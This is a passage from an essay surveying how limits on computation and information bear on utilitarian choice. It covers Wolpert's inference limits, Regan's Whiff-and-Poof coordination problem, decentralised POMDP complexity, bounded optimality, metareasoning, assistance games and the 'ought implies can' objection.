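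*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) shows that some limits on inference remain however fast the computer is. It treats anything that observes, predicts or remembers as an "inference device" set up to answer a question about the universe. Its results hold whatever the laws of physics are, even in a classical universe without chaos. The simplest result is that every device has something it can't infer, such as the correct answer to "Will your answer to this question be no?" If the device answers yes, the correct answer was no, and if it answers no, the correct answer was yes.

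Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knows the present completely and so can foresee the entire future. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) considers adding a second intellect, designed to predict whatever the first can't. This is possible, but the two together count as one device, and there is also a question that this combined device can't answer.

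Wolpert also proved that two devices can't both infer each other if they can be set up independently. Suppose we ask the first device whether the second will answer yes, and ask the second whether the first will answer no. If both answer correctly and the first answers yes, then the second must answer yes, which means the first must answer no. Assuming the first answers no leads to a contradiction in the same way. So if a utilitarian can reliably predict every conclusion of another independent agent, that agent can't reliably predict every conclusion of hers.

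Wolpert claims only that Laplace was wrong "in a limited sense". In the proof, a device fails on a question about its own answer, and a utilitarian seldom needs to answer such questions. To choose between two acts, she has to know what would follow each, but she doesn't have to predict which one she will choose.

Her later choices are harder to leave out. In *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986), Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter describe Professor Procrastinate, whom an editor asks to review a book. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review, but if he accepts, he will never get round to writing it. Suppose a written review is worth 10, a refusal is worth 6 because someone else will do it, and an unkept promise is worth 0. The formula selects accepting if the set of acts contains whole plans, but it selects refusing, as Jackson and Pargetter recommend, if the set contains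 only what he can do now and his later choices are predicted.

### Two utilitarians and two buttons

The professor fails to coordinate with his later self, although together they could produce the best outcome. Two people with the same values can fail in a similar way without any weakness of will. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, imagines two agents, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button and can't influence each other. The table shows how good the world will be depending on what they do.

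| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

If neither pushes, Whiff and Poof have each acted rightly by the standard of act utilitarianism, because pushing alone would have reduced the total from 6 to 0. But the total is 4 less than the best outcome, even if each predicted the other perfectly. Each also acts rightly if both push, so the theory allows the best outcome but doesn't guarantee it.

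Suppose Whiff thinks Poof will push with probability p. Pushing is worth 10p and not pushing is worth 6(1 − p), so Whiff should push if p is above 3/8. But Poof is making the same calculation about Whiff, and their shared goal doesn't determine what probabilities they start with.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie replied that rational people of goodwill, who know this about each other, will obviously both push. Regan agrees that they should, but denies that act utilitarianism requires it, since the theory tells Whiff not to push whenever Poof in fact doesn't. They also can't rely on the principle that people in identical positions should act alike. If the world were worth 3 when both push, 4 when exactly one does and 0 when neither does, they would have to act differently to achieve the best outcome.

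One could instead tell everyone to do their part in the plan that would be best if everybody followed it. Whiff then has to push even if Poof won't, and the result is 0. Regan wants a theory to be adaptable, meaning that those who satisfy it, whoever and however many they are, always produce the best results they could produce together, given what everyone else does.

He proves that no theory can be adaptable if satisfying it depends only on which act an agent performs, such as pushing or not pushing. Suppose such a theory were adaptable, and Poof doesn't push. The theory must permit Whiff to do something. Since Whiff may be the only person who satisfies it, whatever it permits must be best given Poof's behaviour, so it permits only not pushing. The same argument applies to Poof when Whiff doesn't push. If neither pushes, both therefore satisfy the theory but produce 6 when they could have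 produced 10, so the theory isn't adaptable. The proof covers act utilitarianism, the usual forms of rule utilitarianism, and any other theory of this type.

Regan's alternative, co-operative utilitarianism, requires each agent to co-operate with whoever else is co-operating to produce the best results possible given how the non-co-operators behave. An agent identifies the willing co-operators, finds out what everyone else will do, works out the best plan for the co-operators, and does his part. The theorem doesn't apply to this theory because it requires certain attitudes and beliefs as well as actions. If neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, at least one of them must have failed to co-operate, perhaps because he wrongly thought the other was selfish.

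Defining who counts as a co-operator is difficult because being willing to co-operate isn't enough. Suppose Poof is willing but miscalculates and concludes that the best plan is for Whiff to push alone, so he doesn't push. Whiff follows the procedure perfectly and pushes, and the result is 0. We can add a step in which each agent checks the others for mistakes and drops anyone who has made one. But Poof might make his mistake in that step, by wrongly deciding that Whiff has miscalculated. We could add another step to catch mistakes in the checking, but agents could make mistakes in that step too, and so on.

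A single step that covers mistakes made in that same step would stop the regress, but it would be circular. Whiff may include Poof only if Poof is making no mistake, and whether Poof is making a mistake depends on whether he is right to include Whiff. Regan therefore rejects such a step and develops a more complicated procedure meant to avoid both problems. He accepts that it would be very hard to apply in most cases, and offers it as proof that an adaptable theory is logically possible. Adaptability, as he defines it, depends only on the consequences of the acts the procedure selects, so the time agents spend checking one another doesn't count against the procedure.

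### Joint plans with separate observations

Even if Whiff and Poof solve this problem by agreeing on a complete plan in advance, they may still have to act on different information. Suppose the machine behind the buttons is broken with probability 1/2, and pushing both buttons produces 0 when it is broken. Each agent has a gauge that shows whether the machine works and is right 90 per cent of the time. The gauges err independently, and neither agent can see the other's.

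If Whiff and Poof never push, the expected value is 6. If each pushes exactly when his own gauge shows that the machine works, it is about 6.5, because the gauges sometimes disagree and then only one agent pushes. If they could compare gauges first and push only when both show a working machine, it would be about 7.6. With separate gauges, Whiff can't decide how to act on his reading by considering the machine alone. He should push on a good reading if Poof will follow his own gauge, but not if Poof plans never to push.

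Computer scientists call a problem of this kind, repeated over many steps, a decentralised POMDP. The agents share one goal, but each must choose acts based on its own observations. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013), by Daniel Bernstein and colleagues, proves that deciding whether any joint plan reaches a given expected value is NEXP-complete for two or more agents and a finite horizon. NEXP contains the yes-or-no problems for which one can check a proposed solution in exponential time. With three or more agents, the problem is just as hard even if their combined observations reveal the complete state of the world.

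A single agent's POMDP is only PSPACE-complete, because a program can work through one sequence of observations at a time. After each sequence, the agent can summarise everything it has learned as a set of probabilities and use them to choose its best continuation. Two agents with different observations have no common set of probabilities. Whiff's best act after a given sequence depends on what Poof would do after every sequence that Poof might have seen, and Poof's best acts depend on Whiff's plan in the same way. Changing one entry in Poof's plan can alter many entries in Whiff's, so a program has to evaluate whole pairs of plans, and the length of each plan grows exponentially with the number of steps. With two acts, two possible observations and five steps, each agent has about two billion plans, which makes about 5 × 10¹⁸ pairs.

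This intractability is also more certain, because it doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture. Bernstein and colleagues point out that NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, communication that makes all observations public turns the problem back into a single-agent one, which is easier but still PSPACE-complete. However, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that adding communication left the worst-case complexity unchanged in every class of problems they studied. The two claims are compatible because, when messages are costly or can't convey everything, the agents also have to plan when to send them and what to include.

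Goldman and Zilberstein also identify easier cases, with complexity as low as P, in which each agent affects and observes only its own part of the world and the shared goal has a suitable form. Two relief teams in separate valleys might come close to meeting these conditions, but two teams treating the same patients would not.

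## Acting with limited computation

In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage described a person who has to bet money on a remote digit of π. Expected utility theory requires her to act on everything that follows from what she knows, including the digit, so she has to calculate it even if the calculation costs more than the prize. The utilitarian formula has the same defect, because it ranks acts as if ranking them took no time or computation. While a relief team compares plans for two valleys, people in both go hungry. A sensible requirement for such a team must account for its limited time and computing power.

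### From the best act to the best program

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) begins with the perfectly rational agent, which takes the best act at every instant given what it has observed. No such agent exists outside trivial environments, because choosing takes time. Computer scientists had often settled for programs that eventually return the act that was best when they started. A chess program of this kind finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

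Their alternative is bounded optimality, the property of a program that does at least as well as any other program its machine could run. Let M be a machine, l a program that M can run, and p(E) the probability that the program will face environment E. The value of the program is

V(l) = Σ_E p(E) × W(h(l, M, E))

where h(l, M, E) is the history that results when M runs l in E. (Russell and Subramanian allow any utility function in place of the welfare function W.) A bounded-optimal program has the greatest V among all programs for M. The time it spends thinking needs no separate penalty, because the history already includes whatever happens in the meantime.

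A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2 to the power of 67,108,864 different programs. Because that number is finite, at least one of the programs has the best expected score in chess tournaments. A requirement to run such a program can therefore be met, even though there may be no program that can play the best move every time. For example, a program that searched to the end of the game would run out of time and lose.

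Suppose a hospital needs a program to assign patients after an accident, and the program can use one of three procedures. The quick one takes 2 minutes and produces a decision worth 4, the standard one takes 5 minutes and produces a decision worth 6, and the thorough one takes 9 minutes and produces a decision worth 9.

| Time pressure | Quick | Standard | Thorough | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
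| Deadline at 8 minutes | 4 | 6 | 0 | Standard |
| Each minute costs 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Quick |
| Deadline at a random moment within 10 minutes | 3.2 | 3 | 0.9 | Quick, then standard (3.8) |

In the last row, the program runs the quick procedure first, then uses the remaining time for the standard one. It acts on the quick decision if the deadline comes between the second and seventh minutes, and on the standard one if the deadline comes later. This sequence is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.8. Russell and Subramanian prove that in such environments a single procedure is always enough when the deadline or the utility lost per minute is known, but that an uncertain deadline can require a sequence.

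They also describe a program for designers who don't know what the time pressure will be. It runs procedures one after another, each suited to a deadline twice as long as the last: 1 minute, 2, 4, 8 and so on. If the ideal program would act after t minutes, some procedure in this series has a deadline between t and 2t, and the program finishes it within 4t minutes. A machine four times as fast therefore makes up for not knowing the deadline.

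Bounded optimality sets an attainable standard, but finding the best program can be harder than making the original choice. Russell and Subramanian found provably best programs only for very simple agents, such as a mail sorter that must read each address before the next letter arrives. The best program also depends on p(E), so a designer who misjudges which emergencies are likely will choose the wrong one. Since V is an average, a bounded-optimal program can also choose badly in a particular case, as when the quick procedure overlooks a patient whom the thorough one might have saved.

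### Deciding how long to think

The hospital's designers can take their time comparing programs, but an agent without a designer has to decide for itself how long to think. This is a problem of metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning. *How to Decide How to Decide How to...* (Lipman, 1991) gives the example of an agent who can take $100 or a second prize, which is nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. The rules determine which prize is larger, but she can't tell which it is just by reading them. If she thinks the number is as likely to be prime as not, both prizes have an expected value of $100. Testing the number first would let her pick the larger prize, which raises the expected value to 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 200 = $150, so a test is worth up to $50 to her.

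She may not know how much the test will cost, though. She could buy a book of algorithms to find out, but may not know whether the book is worth its price either. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) points out that subtracting the disutility of thinking from the utility of each option leads to a similar problem, because calculating the reduced utilities takes more thinking, whose disutility the agent would also have to subtract.

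Lipman shows that this regress doesn't make the idea of an optimal procedure incoherent. Let O be a set of options, U(O) the agent's uncertainty about them, and D(U(O)) the larger set that adds every way of reducing this uncertainty. He looks for a set that contains all these additions, so that O = D(U(O)). Repeating the enlargement through every finite level may not produce such a set, because a procedure can use a calculation from the first level, then one from the second, and so on, and so belong to no finite level. Lipman therefore continues the sequence beyond the finite levels, using infinite ordinal numbers, and proves that it eventually stops growing if no single calculation draws on too many levels. The finite levels are enough if calculations have finitely many possible outputs, procedures have a limited number of steps, and each calculation draws on finitely many levels.

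The economist constructs these levels to model the agent, who doesn't go through them herself. She simply chooses the option she perceives as best. This is a weak requirement for a moral theory, because perceptions can be badly wrong. An official who sincerely thinks that horoscopes are the most efficient way to evaluate flood defences would satisfy it.

In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Thorstad (2022) also doubts that the infinite problem has much to do with the one limited agents face, since each further level takes more effort to solve and soon brings little benefit. He proposes judging acts and ways of deliberating separately. In his example, someone booking a hotel for a conference takes the first room that costs under $150, is within five miles, and has three stars and breakfast. She passes over an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away. Thorstad would say that her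 search may have been rational, given the time and effort a longer one would have taken, although the booking was not. A utilitarian could likewise say that an official was right to use a quick method but that the resulting act was wrong. Judging the method still requires comparing its expected value with that of other methods.

*Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) proves that even simple versions of this comparison are hard. In its first problem, an agent divides its thinking time among several tasks and knows exactly how much any amount of time would improve each task. For example, a newspaper has five hours to improve its delivery routes in three cities, and it saves the most by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With one more hour, it would save the most by spending all six on the third city instead.

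To see why this can be hard, suppose each task brings no benefit during a set-up period and then one unit per hour until its possible benefit runs out. If an agent has C + V hours and wants V units of benefit, it needs V productive hours and has C hours left for set-ups. It must therefore find tasks whose set-up periods total at most C and whose possible benefits total at least V. This is the knapsack problem of packing valuable items into a bag of limited capacity, which is NP-hard. As with the food parcels, a step-by-step method works well when the numbers are small. The problem is also easy if each extra hour on a task brings less benefit than the one before, because the agent can then spend each hour wherever it adds the most benefit.

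The second problem adds uncertainty about what thinking will reveal. A robot can dig at one of three sites or not dig at all, which is worth 1. The first site has gold, worth 5, with probability 1/8. The second has silver, worth 3, with probability 1/2, and the third has copper, worth 2, also with probability 1/2. The tests for silver and copper are perfect, while the test for gold sometimes errs. The robot has five hours for testing. The silver test takes three hours and the others take two hours each. It should test for silver first, then for gold if it finds silver, or for copper if it doesn't. This raises its expected utility from 1.5 to about 2.28. Finding the best first test is NP-hard in general, even if the robot can test each option only once and all final values are −1, 0 or 1.

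In the third problem, the agent chooses which questions to ask to find out what state the world is in, and deciding how well it can do is PSPACE-hard. Conitzer and Sandholm conclude that agents need approximate methods or easier special cases. They don't regard these results as an argument against metareasoning. Even an easy case may not be worth solving. According to *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015), deciding when to stop planning can be done in polynomial time for one common class of problems but still takes appreciably more computation than solving the original problem.

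### Sampling possible futures

An agent can save computation by giving up exactness. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) analyses one way to do this. The method requires a simulator that takes a state and an act and returns a possible next state with the correct probability. The agent simulates each available act C times from its present state, then repeats this from every resulting state until it has looked H steps ahead. It then works backwards, averaging over the samples for each act and keeping the act with the highest average. It performs the best first act, observes what happens and starts again.

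With k acts, the last step contains (kC)ᴴ simulated states. Two acts and ten samples give 8,000 states for a horizon of 3 and about 10¹³ for a horizon of 10. This count doesn't depend on the number of states in the world, just as the accuracy of simulating a Bayesian network forwards didn't depend on the number of variables. The sampling method therefore needs no more samples for a world of a hundred yes-or-no variables than for one with a thousand states, whereas a planner that has to visit every state couldn't handle the hundred variables.

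Exponential growth with the horizon is unavoidable for any method that can learn about the world only through such a simulator. If only one long sequence of left and right turns leads to a reward, the planner faces the same problem as the town looking for the one good set of measures among a billion.

This is a serious limitation for a patient utilitarian. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent has to look 917 steps ahead to come within 0.01 of the best total. Even if it had only two acts and sampled each once at every state, it would produce 2⁹¹⁷ states. The agent also needs more samples when the range of possible welfare is wider, because rare catastrophes are easy to miss.

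Practical planners spend most of their simulations on acts that look promising. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess, Go and shogi, also avoids simulating games to the end by using a neural network to estimate who will win from a given position. It can test these estimates by playing millions of games. A utilitarian would need similar estimates of how well the world will go after the last simulated step, but can't replay the world to test them.

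### Breadth against depth

An agent can simplify its model of the present as well as shorten its view of the future. Kanwal and colleagues studied how these two economies compete in *Bounded Morality*, which they presented at a workshop on machine ethics in January 2026. They represent the morally relevant world as a network whose nodes are people or other entities and whose links show who directly affects whom. The breadth b of a model is the number of nodes plus the number of links. If everyone affects everyone else, breadth grows quickly, from 55 for ten people to 5,050 for a hundred. Depth is the horizon H. Their simplified cost model is

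Cost = αb + βbHᵖ

where α is the cost of representing each node or link, β sets the cost of simulating it, and p, which is at least 1, determines how fast this cost rises with the horizon. For a budget B, the greatest possible horizon is

H = (B/(βb) − α/β)^(1/p)

With a budget of 1,000 and α, β and p all equal to 1, a model of breadth 10 can predict 99 steps ahead, and one of breadth 100 only 9. When the budget is large, multiplying the breadth by ten divides the horizon by about ten if p is 1, and by about three if p is 2.

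The formula behind this relation, which Kanwal and colleagues chose for its simplicity, omits the computation needed to compare plans. If the agent has two acts at each step and simulates every sequence, the second term becomes βbH × 2ᴴ. The horizon is then only 4 for a breadth of 10 and 2 for a breadth of 100. Considering fewer people therefore extends the horizon much less than under the simple formula, unless the agent can search plans efficiently.

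The worked example is a social network with two extremists, two moderates and one connector, the only account linked to both groups. Polarisation starts at 1 for the extremists, 0.6 for the connector and 0 for the moderates. At each step, an account's polarisation moves towards the average of its own level and those of the accounts it is linked to. A moderator can impose sanctions once, at the start. A sanction lowers an account's polarisation to 0.2 and reduces its influence to a tenth, but causes resentment, which raises the account's polarisation at every later step and fades by 5 per cent a step. Welfare falls with the square of each account's polarisation and, to a smaller extent, with disagreement between linked accounts. Welfare at each step counts 0.9 times as much as at the one before.

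| Horizon | No sanctions | Extremists only | Extremists and connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.765 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −1.304 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| Infinite | −1.348 | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator with a horizon of 2 sanctions all three accounts, which leads to a regret of about 0.32 compared with sanctioning only the extremists. (The figures in the first row cover the starting state and one later step, although the paper's formula includes a second later step. Adding it gives −0.372 and −0.177 for the two sanctions, so the choice stays the same.)

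Kanwal and colleagues' equations suggest that the reversal occurs because the wider sanction protects the moderates but makes the extremists more polarised, and the welfare function gives all five accounts equal weight. The paper instead attributes the reversal to resentment that spreads from the connector through the entire network. Five steps after the wider sanction, the moderates' polarisation is only about 0.04, compared with 0.13 after the narrower one, while the extremists' is 0.58, compared with 0.33. If the moderator sanctions only the extremists, they are influenced mainly by the connector, whom the moderates keep relatively calm. If the moderator sanctions the connector too, the extremists are influenced just as much by each other, and all three are resentful.

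A model with too little breadth can cause the same mistake. If the moderator treats the extremists and the connector as one group, the framework requires the same treatment for all three. The moderator then cannot choose the narrower sanction, and looking further ahead does not remove the regret. Grouping the two extremists together and the two moderates together does no harm, because it still separates the extremists from the connector.

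The framework assumes that the agent knows the welfare function and the laws of its world, and that it always finds the best plan its model allows. Kanwal and colleagues let every plan unfold under the true laws, so even a coarse model predicts perfectly. The most important omission is the computation that metareasoning requires. An allocation rule selects a breadth and a horizon based on the state of the world and the budget, but using the rule is assumed to take no computation. The moderator would already have to know that the connector is special to know that a model must represent it separately.

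### Preferences as a hidden variable

Kanwal and colleagues also take people's preferences as given. In an assistance game, the assistant has to learn them. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced these games in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A person and an assistant act in the same world and share one utility function, but only the person knows it. The assistant starts with probabilities for the possible utility functions and revises them as it watches the person act.

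The assistant's problem is like that of the doctor who didn't know which disease her patient had, except that the assistant doesn't know what the person wants. Suppose a neighbour wants either a hedge or a fence. Providing the right one has a value of 10, providing the wrong one has a value of −10, and asking first subtracts 1 and always gets a true answer. If the assistant assigns probability q to the neighbour wanting a hedge, planting one has an expected value of 20q − 10, while asking first has a value of 9. The assistant should therefore ask unless it is at least 95 per cent sure of one of the two, and it needs no separate rule telling it to be cautious.

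Assistance games are also as hard to plan for as other problems with hidden variables. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues tested a practical method in the building game Minecraft. The person has one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures in mind, and the assistant has to help build it without being told which. Their method extends AlphaZero's search with a neural network that predicts the person's next actions and the reward. The assistant did better than assistants that learned by imitating people or by trial and error without planning. In a study with human participants, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building.

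This shows that an assistant can act usefully under enormous uncertainty about goals without considering each possible goal separately. But the task avoids most of the difficulties of utilitarian choice, because each game has one person with one fixed goal, and the researchers can check which blocks belong to the target. The assistant also needs a model of how people with a given goal behave. If that model misrepresents their mistakes, the assistant faces Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again, and more observation may make it confident of the wrong goal. To serve several people, the assistant also needs a welfare function, and people may then exaggerate their preferences to influence the assistant. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), by Arnaud Fickinger and colleagues, connects this exaggeration to impossibility theorems about voting.

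### Approximating an agreement

An AI system with limited computation could approximate a contractualist standard instead of a utilitarian sum. According to contractualism, acts are justified by agreements that the people affected would accept under suitable conditions. Actual negotiation takes time and effort, so in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), Sydney Levine and colleagues propose that AI systems approximate its result with a set of heuristics that trade off accuracy against effort. A system might follow an established rule in a routine case and work out what the parties would agree to in an unusual one.

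Suppose Clara and David share a yard. A workshop would be worth 9 to Clara and −1 to David, while a garden would be worth 3 to each. The workshop has the higher total, 8 compared with 6. If both have to consent and neither can compensate the other, they will agree on the garden. The quick rule "leave nobody worse off" therefore gives the contractualist answer with very little computation, but it has a regret of 2 by the utilitarian standard. If Clara can compensate David, both may accept the workshop.

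The same shortcut can therefore approximate one theory well and another poorly. Kanwal and colleagues describe contractualism as a strategy for agents who can consider only a few people but can think about them in depth, and they measure its regret against a fixed total of welfare. In earlier work on human moral thinking, Levine and colleagues instead treated reasoning about consequences as a shortcut to what people would agree to. Limits on computation explain why agents need shortcuts, but they can't determine which ideal the shortcuts should approximate. Both proposals also face the metareasoning problem, because they need a way to decide when a shortcut is good enough.

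### Predicting what people say they want

A utilitarian with little time might predict people's preferences instead of asking about them. Joon Sung Park and colleagues tested this in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then had a language model use each transcript to answer survey questions as that person. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the model matched about 69 per cent of people's answers. When the same people took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated about 81 per cent of their earlier answers. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the study's main result of 85 per cent. Models given only demographic characteristics reached about 71 per cent on the same scale.

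A later test covered more kinds of questions and was less encouraging. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (2025), Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues compared people with simulated versions of them in 19 preregistered studies. Simulations given detailed information about each person were 75 per cent accurate, but so were simulations given only demographics. The detailed information did improve the correlation between people's answers and those of their simulations, but only to about 0.2.

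Predictions can have high accuracy but low correlation when people mostly agree. If 80 of 100 residents want to keep a forest, a program that predicts this answer for everyone is right 80 per cent of the time but can't identify any of the 20 who disagree. An estimate of the majority view may be enough for a vote but not for a utilitarian sum, because the 20 may have much more at stake. Both studies used language models that newer ones have surpassed, so their figures don't set a limit on what later models can predict.

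A more accurate model would still only predict people's answers. It could predict that Bob will refuse to buy the safety device without distinguishing the effect of his values from the effect of his mistake about the risk. Someone who repeats an answer after two weeks may still give a different one after living with the result for ten years. Predicting people's ratings accurately also doesn't put those ratings on a common scale.

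## Whether intractability counts against utilitarianism

Agents with limited time usually have to settle for less than the best act, but act utilitarianism says that any act short of the best is wrong. One enduring criticism, which Mulgan examines in *Practicality*, is that utilitarianism is unworkable because it depends on precise calculations. An objector could put it this way:

1. If an agent ought to do something, she can do it.
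2. No agent can compute the best act.
3. So it is false that agents ought to do the best act.

The argument also needs the premise that someone who can't compute which act is best can't do the best act. Its first premise is about doing and its second is about computing, and people do many things without computing them.

Most philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", though there are apparent exceptions. In Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's example, a man promises to meet a friend at six but goes to a film at five, knowing he will miss the meeting. By half past five he can't keep his promise, yet many of us would say that he still ought to be there at six. This doesn't help the utilitarian much, because the man is to blame for his inability, whereas nobody is to blame for thinking more slowly than a perfect calculator.

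The utilitarian formula already satisfies the premise in one respect. It selects only from the available acts, so it never requires someone who can't swim to swim out to a drowning child.

### Told to beat a chess champion

*The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism* (Howard-Snyder, 1997) supports the missing premise with an analogy. Suppose something important depends on a beginner beating the chess champion Anatoly Karpov. She can make any legal move, and at least one series of moves would beat him, but she still can't beat him. Howard-Snyder argues that we likewise can't produce the best consequences available to us, even though one of the acts we can perform would produce them.

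On her account, someone can do something only if trying to do it would make success very likely. Pete Sampras can serve an ace against most tennis players, even though he sometimes fails. J. L. Austin was more generous, holding that a golfer who sinks a difficult putt shows that he was able to sink it. Southwood and Wiens, in *"Actual" does not imply "feasible"*, support the stricter view on a related question, arguing that achieving something doesn't prove it was feasible, because the success may have been a fluke.

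Erik Carlson replied to Howard-Snyder in 1999 with the example of a safe whose combination, 448-961-5237, you don't know. You can open the safe in a weak sense, because you can dial any ten-digit number, including this one, but you can't open it in a stronger sense, because you would almost certainly fail if you tried. Carlson argues first that we can produce the best consequences in the weak sense. He then argues that, even if "ought" requires the stronger sense, utilitarianism only tells you to dial 448-961-5237, which you can do in both senses.

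Andrić (2016) rejects the first reply, using an example of Eric Wiland's. You can type every letter of an article that explains how to cure AIDS, but it would be absurd to conclude that you can write the article and are acting wrongly by not writing it. Andrić defends a version of the second reply. Howard-Snyder had objected that this reply turns utilitarianism into a huge list of unrelated duties, so that one person must move a pawn and another must check her email. Andrić answers that the theory still explains what these duties have in common by stating what makes an act obligatory, and that it need not add a separate duty to follow the instruction "do whatever is best".

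This seems enough to block the argument, but it means conceding that most people can't follow that instruction. Mozaffar Qizilbash, in *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism: A Comment* (1999), agrees that Howard-Snyder should have taken the restriction to performable acts more seriously, but thinks other arguments from "ought implies can" still discredit the restricted theory.

The missing premise may also count against other moral theories. Suppose you open a door and injure someone you had no reason to expect behind it. Andrić points out that a theory based on rights may say you ought not to have opened the door, although you couldn't have known this. Andrew Cortens objected more generally that if ignorance removes obligations, people who can't discover the correct moral theory would have no obligation to do what it requires. Howard-Snyder replied that it is usually clear what we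 ought to do, even when the underlying theory isn't. This reply assumes that the correct theory mostly agrees with our ordinary judgments, which some utilitarians would dispute.

### A standard and a method

Andrić's reply relies on a distinction that R. Eugene Bales drew in *Act-Utilitarianism* (1971). A criterion of rightness states what makes an act right, whether or not anyone can use it to choose. A decision procedure is a method an agent can follow to choose an act. The shortest route through forty towns is the one with the fewest kilometres, even if no driver can find it. Likewise, the utilitarian formula could be the correct criterion of rightness and still be a terrible decision procedure.

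Agents who cannot compute the best act still need a procedure for deciding what to do. R. M. Hare, in *Moral Thinking* (1981), imagined an archangel with superhuman knowledge and thinking and no human weaknesses. The archangel needs no moral rules, because it can work out the best act each time. Hare contrasted it with someone who can only follow the rules he has learned, and thought we all resemble both to some degree. He argued that we should rely on fairly simple principles in everyday life (the intuitive level), and use calm moments to decide which principles to have and what to do when they conflict (the critical level). In his view, the best principles are those that would bring our conduct closest to the archangel's.

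Peter Railton's *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984) extends this idea from rules to character. Juan and his wife Linda live apart and usually see each other only every second week. When she seems depressed, he makes an extra trip to see her with money that could have helped dig a well in a drought-stricken village. If the trip adds 5 to total welfare and the well would have added 9, the trip was wrong by the utilitarian criterion. But a man who would leave Linda alone for a gain of 4 might be incapable of the kind of love that makes both their lives go well. Railton's sophisticated consequentialist tries to lead a life that meets the criterion, without committing to any particular way of making decisions.

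Critics reply that finding the best rules or the best character is an even harder computation. Suppose a rule assigns yes or no to every situation, and each situation is described by three yes-or-no features. Then there are eight kinds of situation and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. With twenty features, there are 1,048,576 kinds of situation and 2 to the power of 1,048,576 possible rules. Evaluating a rule also requires predicting the effects of following it on many occasions, and of other people knowing that one follows it.

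This is a good objection to anyone who claims to have found the best rules. It is a weaker objection to using rules at all, for two reasons. First, choosing a rule once can settle many decisions. If a hospital spends 1,000 hours on a rule for admitting patients and applies it 100,000 times, that is 36 seconds of work per decision. Second, a rule can be an improvement without being the best. The criterion ranks rules whether or not anyone can identify the best one, just as a bounded-optimal program exists even when no designer can identify it.

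A harder problem for Hare is how people should decide when to stop following a rule and think critically, which is a metareasoning problem. The archangel would know which cases deserve the effort, but it doesn't need rules.

### Moving to expected utility

Many utilitarians try to make the theory usable by replacing actual consequences with expected ones. In *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, Feldman (2006) argues that this makes matters worse. He uses an example from Frank Jackson, in which Dr Jill must choose a treatment for John. Drug B will certainly cure him, with some side effects. One of drugs A and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but she has no idea which.

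| Act | Possible values | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribe A | 100 or −100 | 0 |
| Prescribe B | 75 | 75 |
| Prescribe C | 100 or −100 | 0 |
| Prescribe nothing | −50 | −50 |

If only actual consequences matter, the right act is A or C, and Dr Jill can't tell which. Expected utility favours B, which seems to be what a sensible doctor would prescribe.

Feldman objects that this table supplies most of what a real doctor would have to work out herself. She would have to list all her options, and Feldman found at least 24,000 prescription drugs on an American website, which form about 288 million pairs before we consider doses. For each option, she would have to list every way the whole world might go, as far as she knows, and give each a value and a probability. One possible outcome is that John feels better after taking an aspirin, and he and his wife conceive a child who becomes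 as bad as Hitler. Dr Jill has no number in mind for that outcome's value or probability. Even if she had all the numbers, she would not finish the arithmetic before John died.

Some defenders of expected utility, such as J. J. C. Smart, accept that in practice we use rough estimates. Feldman replies that defenders of actual utility can say the same, and guess which act will turn out best. But the two kinds of guess lead to different acts, and a rough estimate of expected utility can be the better guide because it aims at the right quantity. Dr Jill knows that B isn't the best treatment, so guessing which is best would lead her to choose A or C and kill John half the time. Rough estimates of expected utility would lead her to choose B.

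Feldman also denies that agents avoid blame by maximising expected utility. A drunken doctor who gives up on his calculations and hands over the nearest bottle may happen to choose the drug with the greatest expected utility, but he is still to blame. A careful doctor whose calculator fails because of solar radiation may choose one with less expected utility and be blameless. Feldman thinks agents should ask an expert in some cases, toss a coin in others, and calculate only where there are few options and good records of their outcomes.

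Holly Smith gives a more systematic account of usability in *Making Morality Work* (2018). In her core sense, an agent can use a principle if wanting to follow it would lead her, given her beliefs, to derive a prescription from it. The prescription may be wrong, since her beliefs may be false. A stronger sense also requires her to arrive at the act the principle actually prescribes. An overconfident official who is sure his plan is best can therefore use the utilitarian formula in the core sense, while a better-informed colleague who sees the uncertainty can't.

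Smith combines one account of what makes acts right with a ranked list of decision guides, and tells the agent to use the highest-ranked guide that she can. Dr Jill can't use "do what will in fact be best", but may be able to use "maximise expected utility among the treatments you have considered". If she couldn't estimate probabilities, she might fall back on "avoid the worst outcome". This gives almost everyone a guide they can use, and keeps utilitarianism as the account of what makes acts right. However, somebody has to rank the guides, and a guide that works well for doctors may work badly for governments. An agent may also be unsure which of two guides ranks higher.

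### Missing evidence and missing computation

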